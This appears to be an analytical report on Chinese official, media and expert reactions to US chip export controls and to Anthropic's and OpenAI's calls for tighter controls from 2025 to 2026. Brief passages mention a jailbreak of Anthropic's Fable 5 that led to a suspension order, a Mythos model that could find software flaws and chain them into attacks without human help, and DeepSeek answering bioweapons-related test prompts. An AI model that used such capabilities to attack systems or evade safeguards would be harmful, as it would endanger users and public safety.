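# How Chinese officials and commentators read US AI labs' calls for export controls

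## Beijing's official replies to chip controls and DeepSeek bans in 2025

Export controls ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep China from getting the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models, and the machines that make those chips. The argument over these controls sharpened in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones and some US AI companies, especially Anthropic, publicly urged Washington to tighten the controls. Chinese ministries, newspapers, scholars and engineers have been responding ever since, and many of them say that talk of security hides a wish to suppress competitors.

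Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, judge that the early chip controls had only a modest effect, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, made new ones that complied with the rules. Washington has kept extending the controls since. The latest rule, from November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

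DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, reported in December 2024 that it had trained a model on the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), that figure and the low price of R1, the reasoning model that followed in January, sent technology stocks plunging. If a Chinese firm could build such models so cheaply, perhaps the export controls had failed. R1 is also an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its trained parameters and anyone can download and run it. The dispute also involves distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, on which China's commerce ministry made statements in 2026.

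Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the opposite lesson from R1 in a blog post in late January 2025. He wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's people "themselves as adversaries" but that export controls "are one of our most powerful tools" for keeping the US strong in AI, NBC DFW reported.

### Who speaks for China

China's Foreign Ministry holds regular briefings where a spokesperson takes questions from Chinese and foreign reporters. The answers state official policy, usually in very general terms. The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) is responsible for trade policy and can follow its statements with countermeasures. The Foreign Ministry tends to defer to it on chips.

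The Party or the government owns state media such as the news agency Xinhua, the broadcaster CGTN and the newspapers China Daily and Global Times, but their editorials are not government statements. At the Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on March 18, 2025*, a Bloomberg reporter asked about a Global Times editorial on the closing of the US broadcaster Voice of America. Spokesperson Mao Ning declined to comment on "the views of Chinese media". Scholars at state universities also speak for themselves, although newspapers often quote them as experts. The commercial technology press is further from the state, as are accounts on WeChat (a messaging app where magazines and individual writers publish articles) and AI lab employees who post under their own names.

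Censorship affects all of these people. Singer and Sheehan describe how the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, came to dominate AI regulation after 2020, with controlling content as its main concern. They also describe a public dispute over the regulator's April 2023 draft rule, which required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could meet. Scholars held roundtables and published articles against the draft, the search company Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final text in July was milder.

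Chinese experts can disagree in public with a regulator about how to govern Chinese AI. Articles defending US chip controls would be much riskier to publish, so their scarcity is weak evidence that few people hold that view. For the same reason, agreement with the official line is weak evidence of what a writer thinks, and departures from it deserve more weight.

### The AI diffusion rule

Beijing's first official replies of 2025 came a week before DeepSeek released R1. On 13 January the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule, which tightened controls on AI chips and the parameters of advanced models and sorted countries into tiers of access. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, presented the rule as a way to counter circumvention by "countries of concern and malicious actors".

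The Commerce Ministry responded the same day. Its statement, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports* (2025), relied heavily on American critics, citing companies and trade associations that had called the rule hasty and excessive. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun went further at the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*. He accused Washington of "abusing export controls to maliciously suppress China" and said its "real purpose" was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to progress in science. He also cited US technology firms that had spoken "loud and clear" against the measures. Global Times (2025) quoted Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in selling the chips, as saying the rules would do nothing for US security.

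Four months later the Trump administration dropped the rule, partly for a reason close to one of Guo's. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the tiers would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". This supports the Chinese objection to the tiers but not the claim about motive, since the same announcement promised to keep the technology from "our adversaries".

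### The DeepSeek bans

By early February 2025 several governments had restricted DeepSeek. *China never requires companies to secretly collect data*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, listed Italy, Australia, India, the United States, Japan and South Korea among those that had barred state bodies from using the chatbot, and gave security as the reason. Whatever an official types into a hosted chatbot goes to the operator's servers, and a government may reasonably ask who else could read it, especially when the operator is subject to a rival state's laws.

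A reporter from South Korea's Yonhap agency asked Guo about the list of bans at the Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on February 6, 2025*. Guo replied that the government protects data privacy in accordance with the law, and that it had never told a company or individual to collect or store data "against laws" and never would. He added that China objects when others "overstretch the concept of national security" or politicize trade and technology, and that it would protect its companies' lawful rights.

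This is the ministry's fullest reply on the bans, but it denies only illegal data collection. It does not cover demands for data that Chinese law permits, which foreign security officials have most reason to worry about. TASS broadened the denial in its headline by changing "against laws" to "secretly".

CGTN's *China slams politicization of tech as nations restrict DeepSeek* (2025) added to Guo's case the argument that people who download DeepSeek's models and run them on their own machines send no data to anyone. That is an advantage of open-weight models over closed ones, but it doesn't address bans on the hosted chatbot, which does send users' data to DeepSeek.

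On 10 February, China Daily asked the Foreign Ministry a friendlier question about what it thought of a cheap, freely available Chinese model that had impressed the world. In the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2025*, Guo deferred to other authorities on the technical side, supported open-source AI and developing countries' access to it, and said China was "against drawing lines along ideological difference". Global Times reported that he used the same words two days later to object to a speech in Paris in which US Vice President JD Vance had said that authoritarian regimes used AI to control their citizens.

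The briefing of 10 February also shows how flexible the official wording is. Bloomberg asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing was compiling a list of US technology firms to target with antitrust probes. Guo said he was not familiar with it, then said China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicizing trade and technology. The same wording is used to object to a foreign ban on a Chinese product, so a listener learns little from it about either case.

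Beijing used a harsher tone with Taiwan, which it regards as part of China and whose government had banned DeepSeek in public agencies and schools. Xinhua's *Beijing says Taiwan's ban on DeepSeek anti-intellectual, absurd* (2025) reports that Zhu Fenglian of the State Council's Taiwan Affairs Office called security a pretext and accused the island's ruling party of fear and hostility towards mainland technology. Unlike Guo on 6 February, she alleged a motive.

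The Foreign Ministry's replies became shorter in March. On the 10th, journalists asked about a possible US ban on DeepSeek on government devices, which *China vows to safeguard companies amid potential DeepSeek ban* (Mo, 2025) attributes to national-security concerns. Mao Ning answered in two sentences that China opposes overstretching national security and politicizing trade and technology, and that it will safeguard its companies' rights (Foreign Ministry, *Regular Press Conference on March 10, 2025*). When Reuters asked on the 18th about a ban on DeepSeek on US Commerce Department devices, she repeated the two sentences almost word for word. That evening, Global Times printed her reply in *US Commerce dept reportedly mulls DeepSeek ban* (2025), under a headline in which an unnamed expert attributed the ban to "US anxiety over China's AI advancement", a motive the ministry had not mentioned.

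None of these statements mentions that China keeps unlicensed foreign chatbots out of its own market, a much broader restriction than a ban on one department's devices. Singer and Sheehan write that regulation and censorship shielded Chinese technology companies from their major Western competitors in the years before 2020, and the state has since adapted its compulsory algorithm registration to generative AI.

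### Huawei's chips in May

When BIS rescinded the diffusion rule on 13 May 2025, it also warned about Chinese-made chips in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10* (2025), which named three of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, the 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that advanced Chinese chips are probably designed with US software or made on equipment derived from US technology, so somebody probably needed a US licence, for instance to send the design files to the factory. If nobody obtained one, the chip is the product of a violation, and US rules forbid anyone to knowingly buy, use or service it, with penalties that include prison.

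The US Commerce Department's first announcement referred to the use of Ascend chips "anywhere in the world", but Washington then softened this to an alert about risks, Fortune (2025) reported. He Yongqian, a spokeswoman for China's Commerce Ministry, had already complained of unilateral bullying on 15 May, according to Zhong's *US curbs on Chinese chips slammed* (2025). On 19 May the ministry said that the wording had changed but the "discriminatory nature and market-distorting essence" had not, according to CGTN's *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025). CGTN also reported that Chinese officials had protested through the trade-consultation channel and considered the guidance a breach of the truce just reached in Geneva. The ministry had a point on the substance, because the guidance still threatened users with prosecution.

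On 21 May, the ministry said that Washington was abusing export controls "to restrain and suppress China" and warned that anyone who implemented the US measures, or helped to, might be breaking Chinese law (Xinhua, *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"*, 2025). Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* explains that Chinese authorities can summon such a company and order it to change course, and that the injured Chinese firm can sue. A company that avoids Ascend chips for fear of Washington therefore risks punishment in China, and the law has no waiver for it. However, courts have seldom applied the relevant article of the law, and Geopolitechs knows of only one public case.

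The ministry also dismissed the "so-called presumed violations" behind the guidance. "Presumed" is accurate, since BIS argued that violations were likely and left buyers to establish that the licences existed. The ministry did not say whether Huawei's chips had been made without US tools.

### The Entity List in September

Foreign organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List may receive controlled US goods only under licence, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally presumes that it will refuse one. On 12 September 2025, BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* added 32 entries, 23 of them in China, and gave reasons for each. BIS said that two companies had acquired US chip-making equipment for plants of SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker already on the list. It also said that several firms in the Fudan Microelectronics group had supplied the Chinese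 military, and that one of them had also supplied Russian military users.

MOFCOM replied without naming any company. It called security a pretext for "suppressing and containing enterprises" and asked what Washington intended by listing them just before trade talks opened in Spain on 14 September. MOFCOM could have cited the US text to argue the suppression charge in more detail, because BIS's grounds for listing the Fudan firms included their participation in "China's advanced computing and integrated circuit manufacturing and distribution sectors", which describes an industry.

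The larger step followed on 29 September, when BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed ones. BIS said that subsidiaries not named on the list had been a loophole. Holdings are combined, so a company owned 35 percent by one listed firm and 15 percent by another falls under the rule. Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the "50% Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule"* cites an estimate that the number of affected entities would rise from about 3,400 to tens of thousands. It also prints the reply that China's Commerce Ministry issued about an hour after the rule. The ministry called the move "extremely egregious" and demanded an end to the "unreasonable suppression" of Chinese companies, but did not mention the loophole.

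Washington suspended the rule in November 2025, soon after it took effect, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. Beijing has also extended a suspension of its controls on 16 US entities, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) links to trade consultations between the two countries. Both governments' willingness to shelve security rules during trade talks invites the suspicion that the rules were partly bargaining chips.

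### The formula taken apart

The English versions differ a little ("overstretching", "overextending", "generalization"), but the central phrase is the same throughout. Accusing a state of overstretching national security implies that the concept has proper limits, within which a state may restrict trade. The Chinese government also relies on this justification. In October 2025 MOFCOM defended new Chinese controls on rare earths, metals with important military uses, as a lawful way to protect national and international security, and in the same statement accused Washington of a "double standard". White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* points out that the new regime even had a 50 percent ownership rule of its own. The two governments therefore disagree about where the limit lies, and none of the replies offers a test for finding it. MOFCOM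 came nearest by comparing the number of items on each country's control list, over 3,000 for the US and about 900 for China, but this doesn't show which entries are unjustified.

"Politicizing" works in a similar way. It presents the sale of a chip or the use of a chatbot as a commercial matter that a foreign government has made political, which skips the question of whether it involved security to begin with. The replies don't address what Chinese authorities may lawfully obtain from DeepSeek, whether Fudan's chips reached military users, or how SMIC's plants got their equipment. Briefing answers are short by design, and Chinese negotiators may have said more in private, but the public record contains no rebuttal of these concerns.

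The Commerce Ministry used the word "suppression" in its statements on chips, and so did Guo on the diffusion rule. But the Foreign Ministry never used it in its four replies on DeepSeek between February and March. In those replies, it objected to foreign governments' reasoning and left claims about their motive to Global Times and its expert.

In these texts, Chinese officials also criticize only governments. At the 6 February briefing, no reporter asked about Amodei's post, published about a week earlier, and Guo did not mention it. Officials mentioned American companies only in January, to support their case against Washington. The Foreign Ministry had to address a US lab's own decision in September 2025, when Anthropic closed its services to Chinese-owned firms.

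## Chinese reactions to the US labs' moves of 2025

By September, engineers, investors and bloggers in China had been responding to Anthropic for seven months, starting with the essay Dario Amodei published on 29 January 2025, the week after DeepSeek released R1. Some of them engaged with his reasoning more closely than any ministry did.

### Amodei's essay on DeepSeek

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success was no reason to loosen the controls. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so on that trend a lab could now match it for a quarter to a third of the cost. He also judged DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is built, to be weaker than the American models by the equivalent of about a factor of two in training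 cost, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. DeepSeek's reported cost of about $6 million is consistent with this, since it is a fifth of what Sonnet cost if "a few" means three. Amodei thought the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

Amodei argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips, because labs spend what they save on training better models. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips, and if China got them too, the world would be "bipolar". China might then pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China couldn't get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", and only the US and its allies would have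 such models, at least for a while. They might make that lead last, because AI can help to build better AI. He concluded that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. In a footnote he wrote that the goal was to prevent military dominance, and that China should still share in the benefits for science and medicine.

*The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs, collects responses from several WeChat groups of Chinese AI engineers, product managers and investors to which its author belongs. Many members thought that Amodei "isn't entirely wrong", but that he had left out important facts and was being small-minded. One engineer listed him with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among the Americans calling for restrictions, and said that this was now about "picking sides". Another member said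 that blowing out someone else's candle would not make Amodei's own any brighter. One person selected these anonymous remarks, so they don't show how common each view was. The concession that Amodei was partly right is still more informative than the mockery, because nobody in such a group gains anything by conceding a point to him.

One engineer wrote a full rebuttal of Amodei, which readers shared widely. He agreed with Amodei about DeepSeek to a surprising extent, writing that its success was predictable and came from very good engineering with existing tools, without any new architecture. But he disagreed about the controls. He expected a chip shortage to delay Chinese teams in the short term, but thought capital markets, supply chains and Chinese hardware would overcome it in the long run. He thought AI was less like nuclear weapons, which one country can keep from another, than like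 energy or cloud computing, where countries compete by building infrastructure. He therefore considered its global spread irreversible.

Amodei could accept most of this. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but that this was "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would be over by 2030. The engineer's "short term" is the only period Amodei cares about. To refute him, the engineer would have to show that nobody can make a lead of a year or two permanent, but he only asserts it. His comparison with infrastructure helps Amodei, since a country short of chips will have trouble building data centres. But Amodei didn't show that the lead would last either. He wrote that this was unclear, and that there was "at least the possibility" that it would.

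Some Americans were also sceptical of the controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day as Amodei's essay, argues that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers learn to do more with fewer chips. Amodei answered that DeepSeek had plenty of chips and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations.

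### Smuggled chips and a missing model

GenAI Assembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* is much angrier. It reports that many Chinese AI practitioners had said in public that they no longer respected Amodei, and it accuses him of contradicting himself. The essay says he used an unverified rumour about 50,000 smuggled chips to argue that V3 must have cost more than $6 million, then forgot about the smuggling when he claimed that the export controls were working.

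Amodei accepted the $6 million figure but said it covered one training run. He estimated from DeepSeek's chips that the company had spent roughly $1 billion in total. He didn't say that all 50,000 chips were smuggled. He relied on a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that they were a mix of Nvidia H100s, H800s and H20s, and he warned that the report might be wrong. The US had banned sales of the H100 to China from the start, so any that DeepSeek owned must have been smuggled. The H800 was legal until October 2023, and the H20 was still legal when he wrote. In his view, a company can hide $1 billion worth of chips but not $100 billion worth, so export controls can stop China from getting millions of chips even if some are smuggled.

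Amodei wrote that the controls "are actually working", but also that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than the American labs. If so, the controls had not yet held DeepSeek back. His claim that they worked was mostly a prediction about the much larger chip purchases to come.

The essay's second charge is that Amodei had to belittle R1 before Anthropic released its first reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Customers would then compare that model with R1 on ability and price, the author argues. R1 was a cheap and freely available reasoning model, while Claude was among the most expensive models on the market. The author also guessed correctly that Anthropic was preparing a flagship model with stronger reasoning. In February it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had been working on since the previous October.

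Amodei did play down R1. He called it "much less interesting" than V3 and wrote that it "essentially replicates" OpenAI's o1. He never mentioned R1-Zero, a version DeepSeek had trained to reason by trial and error without human-written examples, although many researchers considered it the most important part of the release. This is probably the best example of the omissions the WeChat groups complained about. But the motive explains his tone better than his support for chip controls. He had called for tighter controls a few weeks earlier, before R1 came out, and the essay's author admits that this was not his first such call.

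### The ChinaTalk interview

On 5 February, *ChinaTalk* published a long interview with Amodei (Schneider, 2025). In it he made an argument from AI safety, which the January essay had not done. He said that if the US and China were level, neither could risk slowing down, but if the US were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its own systems safe. The US could get ahead by going faster or by holding China back, and holding China back left more time to be careful. He therefore wanted to ban the H20 as well.

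He also told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests for bioweapons information because it refused nothing, though he didn't think current models were dangerous in this respect. His "number one hope" for DeepSeek's engineers was that they would come to work in the US.

When Amodei criticized authoritarian government, Schneider joked that the interview was "definitely not going viral in China". Several WeChat accounts then published full translations of it. According to ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto*, one translation that included this exchange disappeared from WeChat. Others with the same passage stayed up, as did a video on Bilibili, so Chinese readers could check what Amodei's critics said about him against the interview itself.

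Two of the critics complained of double standards. According to Fengtou Shinian ("Ten Years of Venture Capital"), Amodei was in effect telling Chinese researchers that their model was unsafe and they couldn't get the best chips, so they might as well move to America. That summary is unkind but fair. Amodei's position is consistent, since he objected to what the Chinese government might do with AI, not to the engineers. But his company, Anthropic, was a rival that would obviously gain from hiring them, and it had also run the bioweapons test.

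Another account, whose name means roughly "AI Trends Around the Clock", agreed that AI safety matters but warned against people who use it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Amodei, however, had been open about his aims in January, when he hoped for a world in which the US and its allies take a "commanding and long-lasting lead" and justified it by military power. The technology outlet Zhidongxi thought his views extreme but, unlike the account, saw him as candid, saying he had "openly exposed" the logic behind American policy.

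Other writers called the controls a way to buy time rather than a real effort at safety. Amodei would agree that they buy time, and his own numbers partly support the critics. He set aside six months of a two-year lead for safety. He wanted the other eighteen months partly to keep China from dominating and partly to negotiate international rules from "a position of strength". Zichuan, an investment blogger, noticed this last point and wrote that Amodei wanted dialogue only on Western terms. Zichuan also took him to mean that containing China matters more than safety and that the US can only accelerate. This is less accurate, since Amodei presented the controls as a way to accelerate less.

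### OpenAI's submission in March

OpenAI made stronger claims about DeepSeek itself than Amodei had. On 13 March 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, sent the White House proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and compared it to Huawei. He wrote that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law required the company to hand over user data on demand.

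Such a law would give the state power over DeepSeek, as it does over every company in China, but most readers will understand "state-controlled" differently. Lehane cited no evidence about DeepSeek's ownership or subsidies. He also used the Chinese threat to argue for domestic policies that OpenAI wanted, including protection from US states' AI laws and permission to train on copyrighted material.

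He asked for narrower restrictions than some headlines suggested. He wanted to keep the diffusion rule's three tiers of countries, with China in the lowest, and to coordinate "global bans" on infrastructure such as Huawei chips. For data centres in the top tier, he suggested security conditions that could include a ban on Chinese equipment and on Chinese models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". He did not ask for a general ban on DeepSeek. An American critique, the Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's manifesto neo mercantilism enters global AI governance* (2025), nevertheless summed up the filing as a call to ban a Chinese competitor, and treated the argument as tiresome after similar ones about Huawei and TikTok.

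There was little Chinese response. CGTN's *OpenAI targets China's DeepSeek in letter to U.S. government* (2025) is a short summary with no rebuttal and no official comment. CGTN misquoted Lehane as writing "manipulation by the Chinese government" and wrongly reported that he had accused DeepSeek of intellectual property theft, when he had written that its models more readily explain how to commit such theft.

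No reporter raised the submission at the Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on March 14, 2025* or at its next briefing, the *Regular Press Conference on March 17, 2025*. On March 14, China Daily asked about new industries, and spokesperson Mao Ning named large AI models among China's achievements without mentioning OpenAI. Her reply on March 18, which *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues* (Zhou, 2025) also reported, concerned only the device ban.

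### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned firms

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) is dated 4 September, and the press reported it on the 5th. The company already refused customers in China. The update extended this to any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever the organisation operates. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

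Anthropic's 50 percent rule applies to subsidiaries of any Chinese company, including those with no known military connection, while Washington's rule later that month covered only subsidiaries of companies on US restricted lists. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its employees want, and that subsidiaries could use Claude to build tools for the military.

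Another reason Anthropic gave was that these firms could use distillation to improve their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies headquartered in the United States". Anthropic itself thus listed competition among its concerns in an announcement about national security, which is better evidence for the suppression charge than anything its Chinese critics brought up that month.

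An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the decision would also reduce the company's revenue by an amount in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, a report from the French news agency AFP. The expected loss counts against the idea that Anthropic was only after sales, although it had just raised $13 billion and could afford it. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked on AI in China, told AFP that the immediate effect might be modest because many of the Chinese-owned customers had been choosing Chinese AI anyway.

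AFP asked about the ban at the Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on September 5, 2025*. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that he was not familiar with the specifics, that China opposes politicizing trade and technology and using them "as a weapon and a tool", and that doing so "does no one good". Unlike the ministry's response when governments banned DeepSeek, his reply did not mention overstretching national security or promise to protect Chinese companies. The reply was mild, perhaps because a private company may choose its customers or because Guo had not read the announcement.

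CGTN's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* (2025) also draws on AFP but omits Anthropic's warning about military and intelligence services, which RTÉ printed. The CGTN article ends with Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of pirating their books.

The longest state-media response was *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry* (Liang and Hu, 2025), published on 13 September in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Liang and Hu set the ban in the context of "escalating U.S. technological suppression of China" and left open whether Anthropic had acted on its own or under political pressure. They called the company's claim about military use false, without saying why. Their main argument was that China would not suffer because it has its own good models, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. They supported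 this by quoting users of the American forum Reddit, one of whom thought the ban, like the chip sanctions, would only spur China to innovate.

They added that Anthropic was losing hundreds of millions of dollars and the experience that comes from serving a huge market. These two points are in tension. If Chinese-owned firms were paying Anthropic that much, they must have found Claude better than the Chinese models for at least some of their work. Anthropic also had little access to the Chinese market in the first place, since Beijing doesn't admit foreign chatbots without a licence.

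Liang and Hu also argued that American labs are heading for a dead end by keeping their models closed, while Chinese labs publish theirs and improve faster. They cited a July ranking in which Chinese open models had outperformed "similar products" from Google and Meta. This shows that Chinese labs were making strong open models, but not that closed models improve more slowly. The comparison also doesn't include Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs that had shut China out.

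At least one researcher also left Anthropic partly because of its language about China. The physicist Yao Shunyu, who had joined in October 2024, resigned on 19 September 2025 and moved to Google DeepMind ten days later. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributes about 40 percent of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", above all the recent announcement that had called China an adversarial nation, and the rest to internal matters he could not discuss. He believed that most people at Anthropic would also disagree with the statement, and he still recommended the company to physicists who want to move into AI.

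Amodei had already used the word "adversary" in a February interview with ChinaTalk. He said he had no "animus against a country" but described export controls as a way to "hold back your adversary".

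## Chinese reactions to Anthropic's calls for tighter controls in 2026

Anthropic and Amodei called for tighter controls in three long publications in May, June and September 2026. Most of the Chinese replies discuss why the company wants the controls much more than whether the controls would work.

### The policy paper of 14 May

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) described two possible futures. In one, Washington tightens export controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, it doesn't, and Chinese models are only a few months behind, close enough for the Communist Party to use them for repression, hacking and war. Anthropic put the current American lead at "at least several months". It asked Washington to close three gaps in the controls: chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and sales of chip-making machines. It also wanted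 penalties for distillation, limits on Chinese access to American models, and government help in selling American AI to the rest of the world.

Anthropic thought Chinese labs had the talent to catch up but not the chips. It cited a forecast that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It believed Chinese labs had kept up through distillation and by smuggling American chips or renting them abroad. As an example of smuggling, it pointed to US prosecutors' charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others in connection with $2.5 billion worth of servers diverted to China.

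The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded twice. In *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, Tang and Hu (2026) argued in three sentences that Anthropic was protecting its business and that, "whatever its motives may be", real high-tech companies despise anyone who suppresses foreign competitors.

The longer reply, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), appeared in Science and Technology Daily on 10 June. The newspaper's staff reporters called Anthropic's paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and told the company to stick to technology. They pointed to its job advertisements for geopolitical analysts, with salaries of up to $295,000. They thought Anthropic wanted to make Chinese labs look dependent on American chips and models, to have Washington weaken its competitors, and to sell more abroad with the government's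 help. They attributed these aims to Anthropic's high prices, which they advised it to cut. According to Morph, a US benchmarking company, 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model produces) cost two to three times as much from Anthropic as from OpenAI, and dozens of times as much as from DeepSeek.

They also wrote that they were "setting aside the merits of these proposals", and they did not dispute the Huawei forecast or mention the smuggling case. They wrongly suggested that Anthropic had not advocated dialogue. Anthropic supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, although it expected the most from such talks when the US had a large lead.

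The reporters missed the best evidence for their case, which is that in the future Anthropic prefers, Chinese AI firms "do not compete for global market share" outside a few autocracies. Anthropic therefore saw the near-disappearance of its Chinese competitors from world markets as one benefit of the policy. Its strategic reason was that a country gains influence over those who depend on its data centres and models, but that reason would justify shutting out almost any successful Chinese AI company.

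Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, gave the paper the substantive reply that the newspaper had not. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he attributed the paper to dogma. He noted that in January 2025 Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic now expected it in 2028. His main argument draws on the history of electricity, which took decades to change armies and economies. If AI also takes a decade or more, China will have time to build its own chip industry, which the controls encourage it to do. This is less persuasive if AI speeds up its own development, a possibility Ding mentions only briefly. However, his argument is about how quickly armies and companies adopt a technology, and faster research doesn't guarantee faster adoption.

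### The June essay and the suspended models

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 11 June, dealt mostly with domestic policy and discussed chips in the last of its five parts. He compared AI to nuclear weapons and wrote that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines. He argued that democracies should form a coalition whose members share chips and chip-making machines and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join by meeting its standards, and he hoped that eventually the whole world would. At home, he wanted compulsory independent tests for the largest models and for the government to have the power to block those that posed unacceptable risks.

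The scholars Yao Xu and Guo Borui replied four days later in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They were more careful than Science and Technology Daily, and allowed that safety claims and commercial interests can reinforce each other. They thought Amodei's warnings would help Anthropic with investors before a share sale by advertising its safety work. They also thought compulsory tests would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers, but have little effect on Anthropic, which already runs such tests. The scholars also saw an attempt to repair Anthropic's strained relations with the Trump administration. They noted that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the US, though someone concerned for humanity would presumably ban them everywhere.

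The argument about tests is weaker than it looks, because Amodei would test only models above a threshold of computing power that few start-ups or universities reach. The burden would fall on large developers, including the major Chinese labs, and probably hardest on makers of open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. Amodei justified the distinction on weapons by saying that democracies may need autonomous weapons against an invader, as Ukraine does against Russia. One can reject this reason, but it explains his position without assuming a hidden political motive.

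On 12 June, a day after the essay, the US Commerce Department gave the scholars a stronger example by ordering Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners living in the US, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't easily separate foreigners from its other users, so it switched the models off for everyone. The models stayed off for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

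The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models could do the same things. The Fudan scholars read this reply as an attempt to protect the company's reputation before a share sale. Playing down a risk looks awkward the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked for a government power to block risky models. But he had also asked for independent assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions, so Anthropic could object to this order without contradicting him.

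The scholars concluded that a company that ties itself to national strategy may become a target of that strategy. Some Americans also thought the suspension would hurt US labs. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Axios for *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* that customers could no longer be sure of access to future American models, and that this was "a big advantage to open models", many of which are Chinese.

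### Chinese officials' fear of Mythos

An earlier Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already alarmed Beijing. In April Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, because the model could find flaws in software and combine them into attacks without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as usual.

In August, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relayed a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials thought such models could be offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. Beijing had no immediate plans to act against US labs and wanted a friendly atmosphere before Xi Jinping's visit to the US on 24 September. But it was preparing sanctions and other countermeasures in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies.

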